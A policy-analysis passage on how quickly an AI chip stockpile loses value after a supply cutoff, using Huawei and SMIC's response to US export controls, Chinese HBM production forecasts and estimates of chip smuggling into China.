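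The price of running AI models has fallen even faster. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from better chips and price competition, so an owner of old hardware would gain less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports more directly that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within about a year.

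An owner cut off from new chips could still benefit from much of this progress, because developers publish many of their methods and some release models for anyone to download. In October 2026 the best of these open-weight models was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities, by Epoch AI's measure. An owner with a million H100s could run such a model, and a year later could run a better one on the same chips.

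The owner's rivals benefit from the same algorithms, though, and have more chips to run them on. Better algorithms let the owner do more with its chips, but they don't restore its position relative to rivals unless it finds an important improvement and keeps it secret.

### Which work old chips still do well

The usual view is that AI chips move from the largest training runs to inference as they age. SiliconANGLE rejects Burry's two-to-three-year figure for this reason, and Epoch AI notes that chips stay in wide use after developers stop training frontier models on them.

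SemiAnalysis reports that in 2026 some training work gets its best value from H100s, while inference for many large models runs best on the newest systems. These models are too big for one chip, so they must be split across many chips that exchange data very quickly. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack for this purpose.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replayed recorded sessions of AI agents writing code with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, and counted how many agents each system could serve at once at an acceptable speed. A GB300 system served 61,400 agents per megawatt and the older H200 served 2,600, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Per chip, the figures were 57.5 and 1.4.

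The comparison favors the newer chip because Nvidia tuned the GB300 set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis prepared the one for the H200 and says it may have more room to improve. Still, the gap is so much larger than the usual gain in arithmetic speed that tuning is unlikely to account for all of it. Epoch AI's November figures support this. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. An owner of old chips who wants to run agents on large models is therefore falling behind faster than the owner's share of computing power suggests.

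The owner's chips would still be useful in absolute terms. At 1.4 agents per chip, a million H200s could run 1.4 million coding agents at once. A million H100s would run fewer because they have less memory, but either stock would give a government a very large number of agents to search foreign networks for weaknesses.

### Running costs

Electricity costs little compared with the rent an AI chip earns. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips do. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs about 14 cents an hour, compared with a rental price of $2.35 an hour in March 2026. The rent could fall by more than 90% and still cover the electricity.

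Firms retire chips long before that point because a newer chip would earn more from the same space and power. After a cutoff the owner can't get the newer chip, so this reason disappears. A state may keep its chips running even longer, because it doesn't need to profit from a data centre that serves its army or intelligence agencies, and it can ration electricity in their favour.

### The rates compared

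The table applies each measure to a stock cut off at the end of 2026. It leaves out rental prices, which have recently risen and fallen too much to give a yearly rate. The last two rows start from the estimate that the world has 52 million H100-equivalents.

| Measure | Loss in the first year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips, if 9% fail each year | 9% | 75% |
| Book value, over a six-year life | 17% | 50% |
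| Book value, over a three-year life | 33% | nothing |
| Cost of buying the same computing power new | 33% | 30% |
| Share of world computing power, if growth stays at 2.6-fold a year | 62% | 6% |
| Share of world computing power, if spending on chips stops growing | 48% | 19% |

For a firm that develops frontier models, its share of computing power matters most, because its customers can move to a rival with a better model. Such a firm would feel a cutoff within a year or two, even if it had a million chips that worked as well as ever. Belfield's claim that chips go out of date within years or even months is about right for such a firm. A cloud company that only rents out its chips would stop growing, but in the 2026 market its existing chips would still earn good money.

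How fast a state's stock of chips loses value depends on what the state wants them for. If it wants to train models as strong as its rivals', its stock loses value in the same way as a frontier firm's. Its share of the world's computing power somewhat understates its position, though, because even the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the total at the end of 2025. They also use much of their computing power to serve customers, whereas a state could use its whole stock for one project.

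A state that wants to monitor its population, break into foreign networks or run a model it already has needs enough chips for the job, regardless of how many others have. Better algorithms would make its stock more useful each year, and chip failures, at roughly 9% a year or less, would be the main thing reducing its value.

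## How Huawei and SMIC adapted after the Entity List

A cutoff does less harm to an owner who can get new chips somewhere else. The best-documented case is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, which the United States cut off from the world's leading chip factories in 2020. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the following year, and it went almost three years without a new high-end phone processor. By 2025, though, its revenue was close to its old peak. Its newest processors come from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which is also under American restrictions.

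### How the cutoff took effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which companies may not sell controlled goods without a licence. The listing took effect on 16 May 2019, and BIS said it would presume denial of any licence application. BIS based the listing mainly on a criminal indictment accusing Huawei of supplying Iran in breach of US sanctions.

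The listing covered American goods but not the chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's designs. This was a large gap, since Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer. BIS closed it on 15 May 2020 by extending its controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology and bound for Huawei. TSMC's factories depend on American equipment. In TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), executives said that building an advanced production line without any American content would be extremely difficult even over five to ten years. TSMC had accepted no new Huawei orders since 15 May and planned to ship nothing to Huawei after 14 September. Jia (2020), in *TSMC Won't Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter*, reports that shipments stopped on schedule.

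Huawei might still have bought chips designed by another company. On 10 August Fortune (2020) suggested MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer that also uses TSMC's factories, as a nearly equal substitute. A week later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the control to transactions in which Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, whoever had designed the chip. It also ended a temporary licence that had let some dealings with Huawei continue for 15 months.

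The US Department of Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020, citing evidence of dealings between SMIC and China's military industry (*Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List*, 2020). The restriction was narrower than Huawei's. The Bureau of Industry and Security would presume denial of licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, including extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) equipment, and would consider everything else case by case (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2020). In October 2022 the United States added controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for all of China, while Huawei and SMIC stayed on the Entity List.

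### What Huawei lost

The 2019 listing alone did little visible damage to Huawei. The company's revenue rose 19.1% that year, according to *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year* (Barrett, 2020). Growth slowed to 3.8% in 2020, when revenue reached a record 891 billion yuan. In 2021, the first full year without supply from TSMC, revenue fell to 636.8 billion yuan.

Most of the damage was to Huawei's phone business. TelecomLead's *Huawei CFO reveals details about financial performance for 2021* gives consumer revenue for that year as 243.4 billion yuan, about half the 2020 figure. The consumer business had previously brought in more than half of Huawei's revenue. Part of the fall came from the sale of Huawei's cheaper phone brand, Honor, rather than directly from the cutoff. Net profit rose by 76%, which Li (2022), in *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop*, attributes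 to asset sales and greater efficiency.

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, had 16% of the world market for smartphone processors in the second quarter of 2020, according to TechNode (2022). Its share fell to zero in the third quarter of 2022, when it ran out of chips. Asia Times reported that Huawei could then make only 4G phones, using lower-end chips that the sanctions did not cover.

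Huawei's recovery took years. Its revenue grew by 22% in 2024, and eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* (2026) notes that it again sold more smartphones in China than any other company in 2025. Pan and Chen (2026) put its 2025 revenue at 880.9 billion yuan, still slightly below the 2020 record, and its consumer revenue at 344.5 billion yuan, about 30% below the 2020 level.

Huawei lost more than its return to peak revenue suggests, because it had been growing fast. If its revenue had grown by 10% a year after 2020, about half its 2019 rate, it would have reached roughly 1,435 billion yuan in 2025. Actual revenue was 39% lower. This comparison is rough, because Huawei might have slowed down anyway and would have faced competition from Apple and Samsung. But even with growth of 5% a year, the gap in 2025 would have been more than 200 billion yuan.

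### Stockpiling before the deadline

Huawei began stockpiling at the end of 2018, after Canada arrested its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, and several months before the United States added the company to the Entity List. Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?*, citing Nikkei, says Huawei spent $23.45 billion on stockpiling in 2019 and collected enough essential American components, mainly server processors and programmable chips, to last 18 to 24 months.

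The foreign-chip rule of May 2020 gave Huawei another 120 days by letting TSMC finish orders already in production. TSMC had been increasing its output of Huawei's base-station chips since late 2019. TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020) reports that TSMC shipped more than two million of them before the deadline, enough to keep supplying Chinese mobile networks through at least 2021.

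The stockpile worked well for networks. Huawei's revenue from network operators fell by only 7% in 2021, although an analyst at Counterpoint Research had told Fortune in August 2020 that the company would lose the 5G market "very fast" without TSMC. For phones, stockpiling only delayed the shortage. Huawei had shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, each needing a processor, so even a very large stock could not last long at normal sales. The phone chips lasted two years after TSMC's last delivery, but only because Huawei was by then selling far fewer high-end phones.

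Huawei needed new chips for every phone it sold, while the owner of a million-chip data centre can keep using the chips it has, so the collapse of Huawei's phone business is a poor guide to how quickly a cutoff would affect that owner. Huawei's network business is a slightly better guide, because it could do a lot with a modest number of chips.

Chinese chipmakers used the same tactic for factory equipment. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), the United States typically announces new controls on a predictable schedule, while Japan and the Netherlands follow about six months later or not at all. During the gap, SMIC and others rush to order years' worth of machines. Huawei stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory in much the same way.

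### TSMC dies through intermediaries

Huawei's AI processors are called Ascend. The company launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, and later released the 910B and 910C. The 910B uses one silicon die, and the 910C joins two of them.

TSMC kept making these dies after September 2020. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of export controls, while SMIC was still struggling to produce its own. A contract manufacturer makes chips from its customers' designs, so a buyer that hides its connection to Huawei can order Huawei's chips if nobody checks the design or the customer closely enough. Patel and colleagues blame TSMC's poor screening and write that Huawei has used shell companies.

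SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Shipments for the two years would need roughly two million dies. Huawei's dies from TSMC could have supplied all of them, though SMIC also made some. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the remaining stock to run out within nine months.

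These figures are estimates by one research firm, SemiAnalysis, and other estimates have been much lower. Patel and colleagues reject one reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, Huawei's AI chip business in 2024 and 2025 depended mainly on dies from the supplier that was supposed to have stopped supplying it.

This route probably makes Huawei look better at replacing TSMC than it was. Huawei would have had far fewer AI chips in those years if the foundry had been stricter. But a realistic estimate of what a violator can replace has to include some evasion, particularly by a large, wealthy buyer that can set up new companies faster than governments can list them. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC, which left SMIC more capacity for Ascend dies.

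A registry of governed chips would not necessarily catch this. It could track finished processors that a known supplier sells to a known buyer, but here the buyer ordered bare dies under another name and assembled the processors itself. To prevent that, governments would have to require foundries to check the chip designs they manufacture as well as their customers.

### SMIC's chips without EUV

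When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, a Commerce Department official told reporters that SMIC did not yet have the technology for chips at 10 nanometres and below and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to get there, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). In late August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, whose Kirin 9000S processor SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process.

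(Names such as "7 nanometres" label a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer correspond to any single measurement on the chip. A smaller number means that a factory can fit more transistors into the same area, which generally makes the chip faster and more efficient.)

The official may have been right about the tools but wrong about the rule's effect. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021) pointed out a month after the listing that SMIC might already own much of the equipment it needed. The rule also targeted items "uniquely required" for advanced chips, but many machines can make both older and newer generations. Patel and colleagues give the example of ASML's NXT:1980, a lithography machine that can produce 7-nanometre chips and that ASML could still legally sell to China in 2025, even to some SMIC sites.

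Lithography machines print a chip's circuits with light. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough to print very fine lines in one exposure. SMIC has only deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nanometres. To print finer lines than one DUV exposure allows, a factory splits a layer's pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn, each offset slightly from the last. TSMC also used DUV machines to make its first 7-nanometre chips, in 2018. Splitting the pattern adds steps, each of which takes time and can introduce defects.

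Extra defects reduce the share of working chips most when the chips are large. In a simple model, that share is *e*^(−*A* × *D*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of one-square-centimetre phone processors would work, but only 30% of six-square-centimetre AI dies. This helps explain why SMIC could supply phone chips in 2023 while Huawei still needed TSMC's dies for its AI processors. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend dies because phone processors made better business sense.

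SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside estimates vary too widely to support a precise figure. The evidence on speed is a little better. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. With an eight-month cycle, engineers learn more slowly from mistakes, and customers wait longer for any increase in output.

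SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in November 2025 in the Kirin 9030 processor of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, examined one. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a denser version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology that still doesn't use EUV and is significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026) adds that the Pro version comes entirely from China, including its packaging.

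| Processor | Use | Year | Maker | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000 | Phones | 2020 | TSMC | 5 nm |
| Kirin 9000S | Phones | 2023 | SMIC | 7 nm |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | AI | Mainly 2024–25 | TSMC through intermediaries, and SMIC | 7 nm |
| Kirin 9030 | Phones | 2025 | SMIC | N+3, between 7 and 5 nm |
| Ascend 950PR | AI | 2026 | SMIC | N+3 |

Five years after losing TSMC, Huawei was still using a less advanced process for its best phone than it had used in 2020. SMIC does not seem to be closing the gap with TSMC. *Semiconductors*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, puts SMIC about five years behind TSMC at 7 nanometres. TSMC was already making 5-nanometre chips in volume in 2020, and SMIC had not matched them by the end of 2025.

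An owner that went three years without replacement chips would struggle to stay near the frontier, because its share of the world's computing power would shrink by more than 80%. Huawei also found replacements sooner than a newcomer would, because SMIC already had factories, staff and DUV machines when the cutoff began.

### Money for a domestic supply chain

Before the sanctions, Huawei's orders helped pay for TSMC's progress, making up 14% of its sales in 2019 according to International Business Times. After the cutoff, Huawei had to spend that money elsewhere, and much of it went to Chinese suppliers.

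MITRE (2022), an American non-profit that does research for the US government, looked for the effects of the 2019 and 2020 measures in unusual data such as patents and donations. It concluded that the sanctions had hurt Huawei's finances. It found no rise in Huawei's microelectronics patents, but it did find that Huawei had invested heavily in established Chinese chip companies. MERICS counts 97 companies in which Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, has a stake.

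Huawei later began building factories too. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. It also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Huawei wrote in its 2021 annual report, "The harder things get, the more we invest in the future." Its research spending rose from 142.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 192.3 billion in 2025, about 22% of revenue in both years.

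China might have built much of this without the cutoff. Its national chip fund, which MERICS reports has invested more than 686 billion yuan, began in 2014, five years before the listing. The cutoff gave SMIC a very large customer that had no better option. Otherwise, Huawei would probably have kept buying TSMC's better chips, and SMIC would have had to find another buyer willing to pay for a difficult new process.

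Some of the investment has produced little so far. In September 2025 SMIC was testing a DUV lithography machine from the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng, but MERICS cautions that such tests often come years before volume production. SMIC still relies largely on foreign tools for its leading processes, so the supply chain that Huawei helped finance could be vulnerable to a stricter cutoff.

### What carries over to tampering

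BIS listed Huawei over alleged sanctions violations and wider security concerns, and the official who briefed reporters on SMIC called those restrictions "preemptive". Neither company lost its supply for breaking a rule that the threat of a cutoff was meant to enforce, and the rules did not guarantee either company continued supply if inspectors found it compliant. The case can therefore help to estimate *L*, the loss from a cutoff, but it does not show whether the threat of that loss changes behaviour. The 2018 cutoff of ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, is a closer parallel because Washington imposed it as a penalty for ZTE's breach of an earlier settlement.

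Huawei also had time to prepare. Sixteen months passed between its listing and TSMC's last shipment, and it had started stockpiling before the listing. Suppliers who agreed on the penalty in advance could stop deliveries to a violator within days. But a violator decides when to tamper, so it can place its largest orders first. Chips bought early would become outdated. An inspectorate with a registry might notice the surge in orders, but the surge would be hard to tell from ordinary growth in a market that more than doubles every year.

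Few other violators would have Huawei's resources. It spent more on research in its worst year than most chip companies earn, it could sell to a huge home market, and its government was willing to subsidise the factories it needed. A cloud company cut off by its suppliers could not expect any of this. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money, but they have no equivalent of SMIC. Even with SMIC, which had been operating for two decades, Huawei needed almost three years to obtain a modern phone processor.

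A thorough cutoff may also do more damage than Huawei suffered, because Huawei kept buying 4G phone chips, obtained millions of dies from TSMC and relied on a manufacturer that could still import most of its tools. Patel and colleagues' estimates of the production that evasion made possible support their conclusion that tighter controls, especially on memory, would hold back Chinese AI chip production much further.

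China's experience in 2020 is unlikely to repeat. Huawei had no domestic source of advanced processors then, but SMIC has supplied it with them since 2023. A Chinese owner of governed chips deciding whether to tamper would count on SMIC for some replacement chips from the first day of a cutoff, so its expected loss would be smaller than Huawei's was. The size of the difference depends on how many AI chips SMIC can deliver.

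## Chips a cut-off buyer could still make, smuggle or rent

SMIC can already make more AI processors than Huawei can turn into finished chips, because each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has barely begun to make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will still produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but nearly as much computing power as the million-chip data centre holds.

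If a Chinese company owned that data centre and lost its foreign deliveries, it could compete for some of Huawei's output, buy smuggled Nvidia chips, or rent Nvidia chips in another country. Buyers anywhere can try smuggling and renting, but among the states that suppliers might plausibly cut off, only China has a chip industry that could make replacements.

### How Epoch AI counts Huawei's output

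A simple count of chips would mislead because some are many times faster than others. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Alibaba has sold about 470,000 AI chips of its own design, which together match only 70,500 H100s.

In a 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI multiplies the number of each chip by its performance relative to the H100. It measures performance by peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100. An Ascend 950, Huawei's newest AI chip, counts as about half an H100. The older 910C counts as a little under 0.8 of an H100, based on 16-bit arithmetic because it doesn't support the 8-bit format.

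Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei can make by adding up the memory Huawei can get from each source. The last column below applies the conversion rates to Epoch AI's chip counts.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from a stockpile and from smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
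| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has roughly a seventh of the rated computing power of an Nvidia chip. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, its chips provide only 6% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

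The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year. This gives the total some support, but Epoch AI's largest single item, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from press reports of Huawei's plans. The conversion to H100-equivalents ignores memory and software, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips fall further behind in practice than their specifications suggest.

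The Ascend 950 does less arithmetic on this measure than the 910C, the chip it replaces, because Huawei made it smaller so that SMIC could make it in quantity. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them from TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400 that Huawei expects SMIC to make. At the illustrative defect rate of 0.2 per square centimetre, about 26% of the larger dies would work and about 45% of the smaller ones.

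### Why memory limits production

The logic dies in an AI chip do the arithmetic, and the memory holds the model. Logic can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can deliver numbers, so a chip with slow memory sits idle much of the time. HBM reduces this idle time because its stacked memory is right beside the logic, and thousands of short wires connect the two.

A language model needs fast memory more when it writes an answer than when it reads a prompt. When it reads, it processes many words together and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. When it writes, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to fetch its weights again for each. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the chip must read them all for every token, memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second allows each user at most 40 tokens a second. At 1.6 terabytes a second, the limit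 is 16.

The two versions of the Ascend 950 share the same logic die but have different memory speeds. Huawei puts the slower memory in the 950PR, which it designed for processing prompts, and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

Huawei used foreign HBM for most of its earlier Ascends. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced controls on HBM exports to China and gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China that month and that Chinese buyers accumulated 13 million in all. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

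Huawei will then depend on smugglers and on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT, the country's largest. In October 2026 CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, within two months. Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, citing Reuters, that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips met specifications, against around 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. At these yields, CXMT gets roughly a third as many good chips as SK Hynix from the same number of wafers. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's previous generation.

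The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes CXMT's output as small. Downing's (2026) *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* reports that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026. Without any of those chips, Huawei's output would be about 14% lower.

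The shortage has also raised the price of Chinese chips. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts Huawei's indicated price for the 950DT above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20% to 50% in two months. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At $37,000, the B300 does more than six times as much per dollar, if it still costs about $40,000. A violator that turned to Huawei would get slower chips and fewer H100-equivalents for its money.

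### What Huawei could make from Chinese memory alone

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could produce if it relied entirely on Chinese HBM. It starts from SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, since other Chinese chip designers want it too, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip.

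On these assumptions, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million, so Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's.

The 1% figure understates what a Chinese buyer could get without foreign memory because it leaves out Huawei's 950PR. In 2026 that chip adds about 380,000 H100-equivalents to the 120,000 that Chinese HBM supports, bringing the total to about 500,000, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The 950PR's slow memory limits it to fewer uses. Huawei's published roadmap has no successor with such memory through 2029, but Epoch AI notes that a severe enough shortage could change Huawei's plans.

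More memory would help Huawei a great deal in the next two years and less afterwards. Epoch AI splits the gap in computing power into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it builds per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
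| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The total is the product of the two rows above it. CXMT's growth would close most of the memory gap, but Nvidia's next chips will do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei could put more logic dies beside each stack of memory, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and the supply of logic dies, rather than memory, would limit how many chips it could finish.

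These forecasts depend partly on designs that Nvidia hasn't settled. Reports of the memory in its planned Rubin Ultra chip range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on memory speed than on arithmetic. Measured by memory speed, its output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Epoch AI tests two generous scenarios. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. If China instead expanded its memory factories very fast until 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. By then, a violator cut off at the end of 2026 would have gone more than three years without foreign chips.

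### Why forecasts of Chinese production differ

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about two million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and that Huawei could not produce even a million Ascends without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million need not contradict this, because almost 1.3 million of those chips use either foreign HBM or the slower memory in the 950PR, which Patel and colleagues did not count on.

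The two forecasts give similar numbers of chips with Chinese HBM but different amounts of memory. Epoch AI assumes a version of the 950DT with four stacks, so its 240,000 chips need only about a million stacks, half of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make. Much of the difference comes from timing. Epoch AI assumes CXMT reaches its planned capacity at the end of the year, then adds the five-month delay. Together, these cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

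Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could have supported more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had been able to get the memory. This is why a forecast of Chinese AI chips based on SMIC's factories can be far higher than one based on memory. In *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), TechInsights examines whether SMIC could double its wafer capacity and whether smaller dies in advanced packages could give reasonable yields and large volumes. The Ascend 950 already uses smaller dies. But each finished chip still needs memory, so wafer capacity sets only an upper limit on output.

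Huawei's roadmap covers chip performance more than production volume. The company plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will probably increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make manufacturing harder. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024. Huawei also plans to link 8,192 chips into a single system this year, which could partly make up for each chip's weakness but would not increase the number of chips it can make.

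The most useful of these figures for estimating a violator's loss is probably the 500,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei can make in 2026 from Chinese memory. This is because suppliers that enforced a cutoff thoroughly would try to stop the smuggled HBM, and the stockpile will soon be gone. Other Chinese companies would add to Huawei's output, but ChinaTalk's figures imply that they have supplied less than a quarter of China's domestic computing power so far.

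### Smuggled chips

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time. Roughly 480,000 of the H100-equivalents arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It raised this total to allow for undetected smuggling, and lowered it because some allegations might be false and some chips might not have arrived. Second, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sells. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000.

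The estimate based on allegations depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the diverted chips, a figure based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, so the total could vary eightfold before other adjustments.

ChinaTalk's simulation gives 452,000 H100-equivalents, and CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024 alone. These figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate. Epoch AI also borrowed much of its vendor model from CNAS.

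Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of AI servers at roughly the price of those in the largest American smuggling case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have passed through Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also found a consistent pattern of diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks its tally is almost certainly too low.

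### What the smuggling cases reveal

A few large cases account for most of the chips that investigators have traced. In Operation Gatekeeper, an American prosecution from 2025, Hao Global accepted a plea deal over 1,776 H100s that Epoch AI believes reached China. The Super Micro case of 2026 may involve 80 times as much computing power. Prosecutors allege that employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, helped divert $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips through another company. They explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China in the spring of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion did.

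The Super Micro case and one involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, make up about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites covered the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing chips may not have gone to China. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Super Micro case broke, which shows how much one discovery can change these totals.

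*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the Super Micro defendants also allegedly deceived inspectors by replacing machines that had already gone to China with non-working replica servers, which carried copies of the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

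This deception matters for governed chips because inspectors would identify each chip by its serial number, and a serial-number sticker is easy to copy. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and examine its labels for tampering. They also suggest asking owners to return randomly selected chips at short notice. If a governed chip could be identified by a secret key stored in its circuits, it would be much harder to replace with a dummy, but an inspector would still have to switch it on to check the key.

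Smugglers also benefit from long sales chains. Nvidia sells through server builders and distributors, who often sell through smaller resellers. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what happens to a chip after a reseller gets it unless they know the reseller intends to break the rules. If a supply cutoff bound only the manufacturers, a violator could still try to buy from hundreds of small companies.

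Smuggled chips cost more. Epoch AI lists one deal in which a broker charged $103 million for about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at manufacturers' prices, and another in which a broker charged $230 million for chips worth $180 million. The buyer also goes without Nvidia's repairs and support, which may limit how useful the chips are in large clusters, according to ChinaTalk. A violator with a million chips would probably have the staff to manage without that help.

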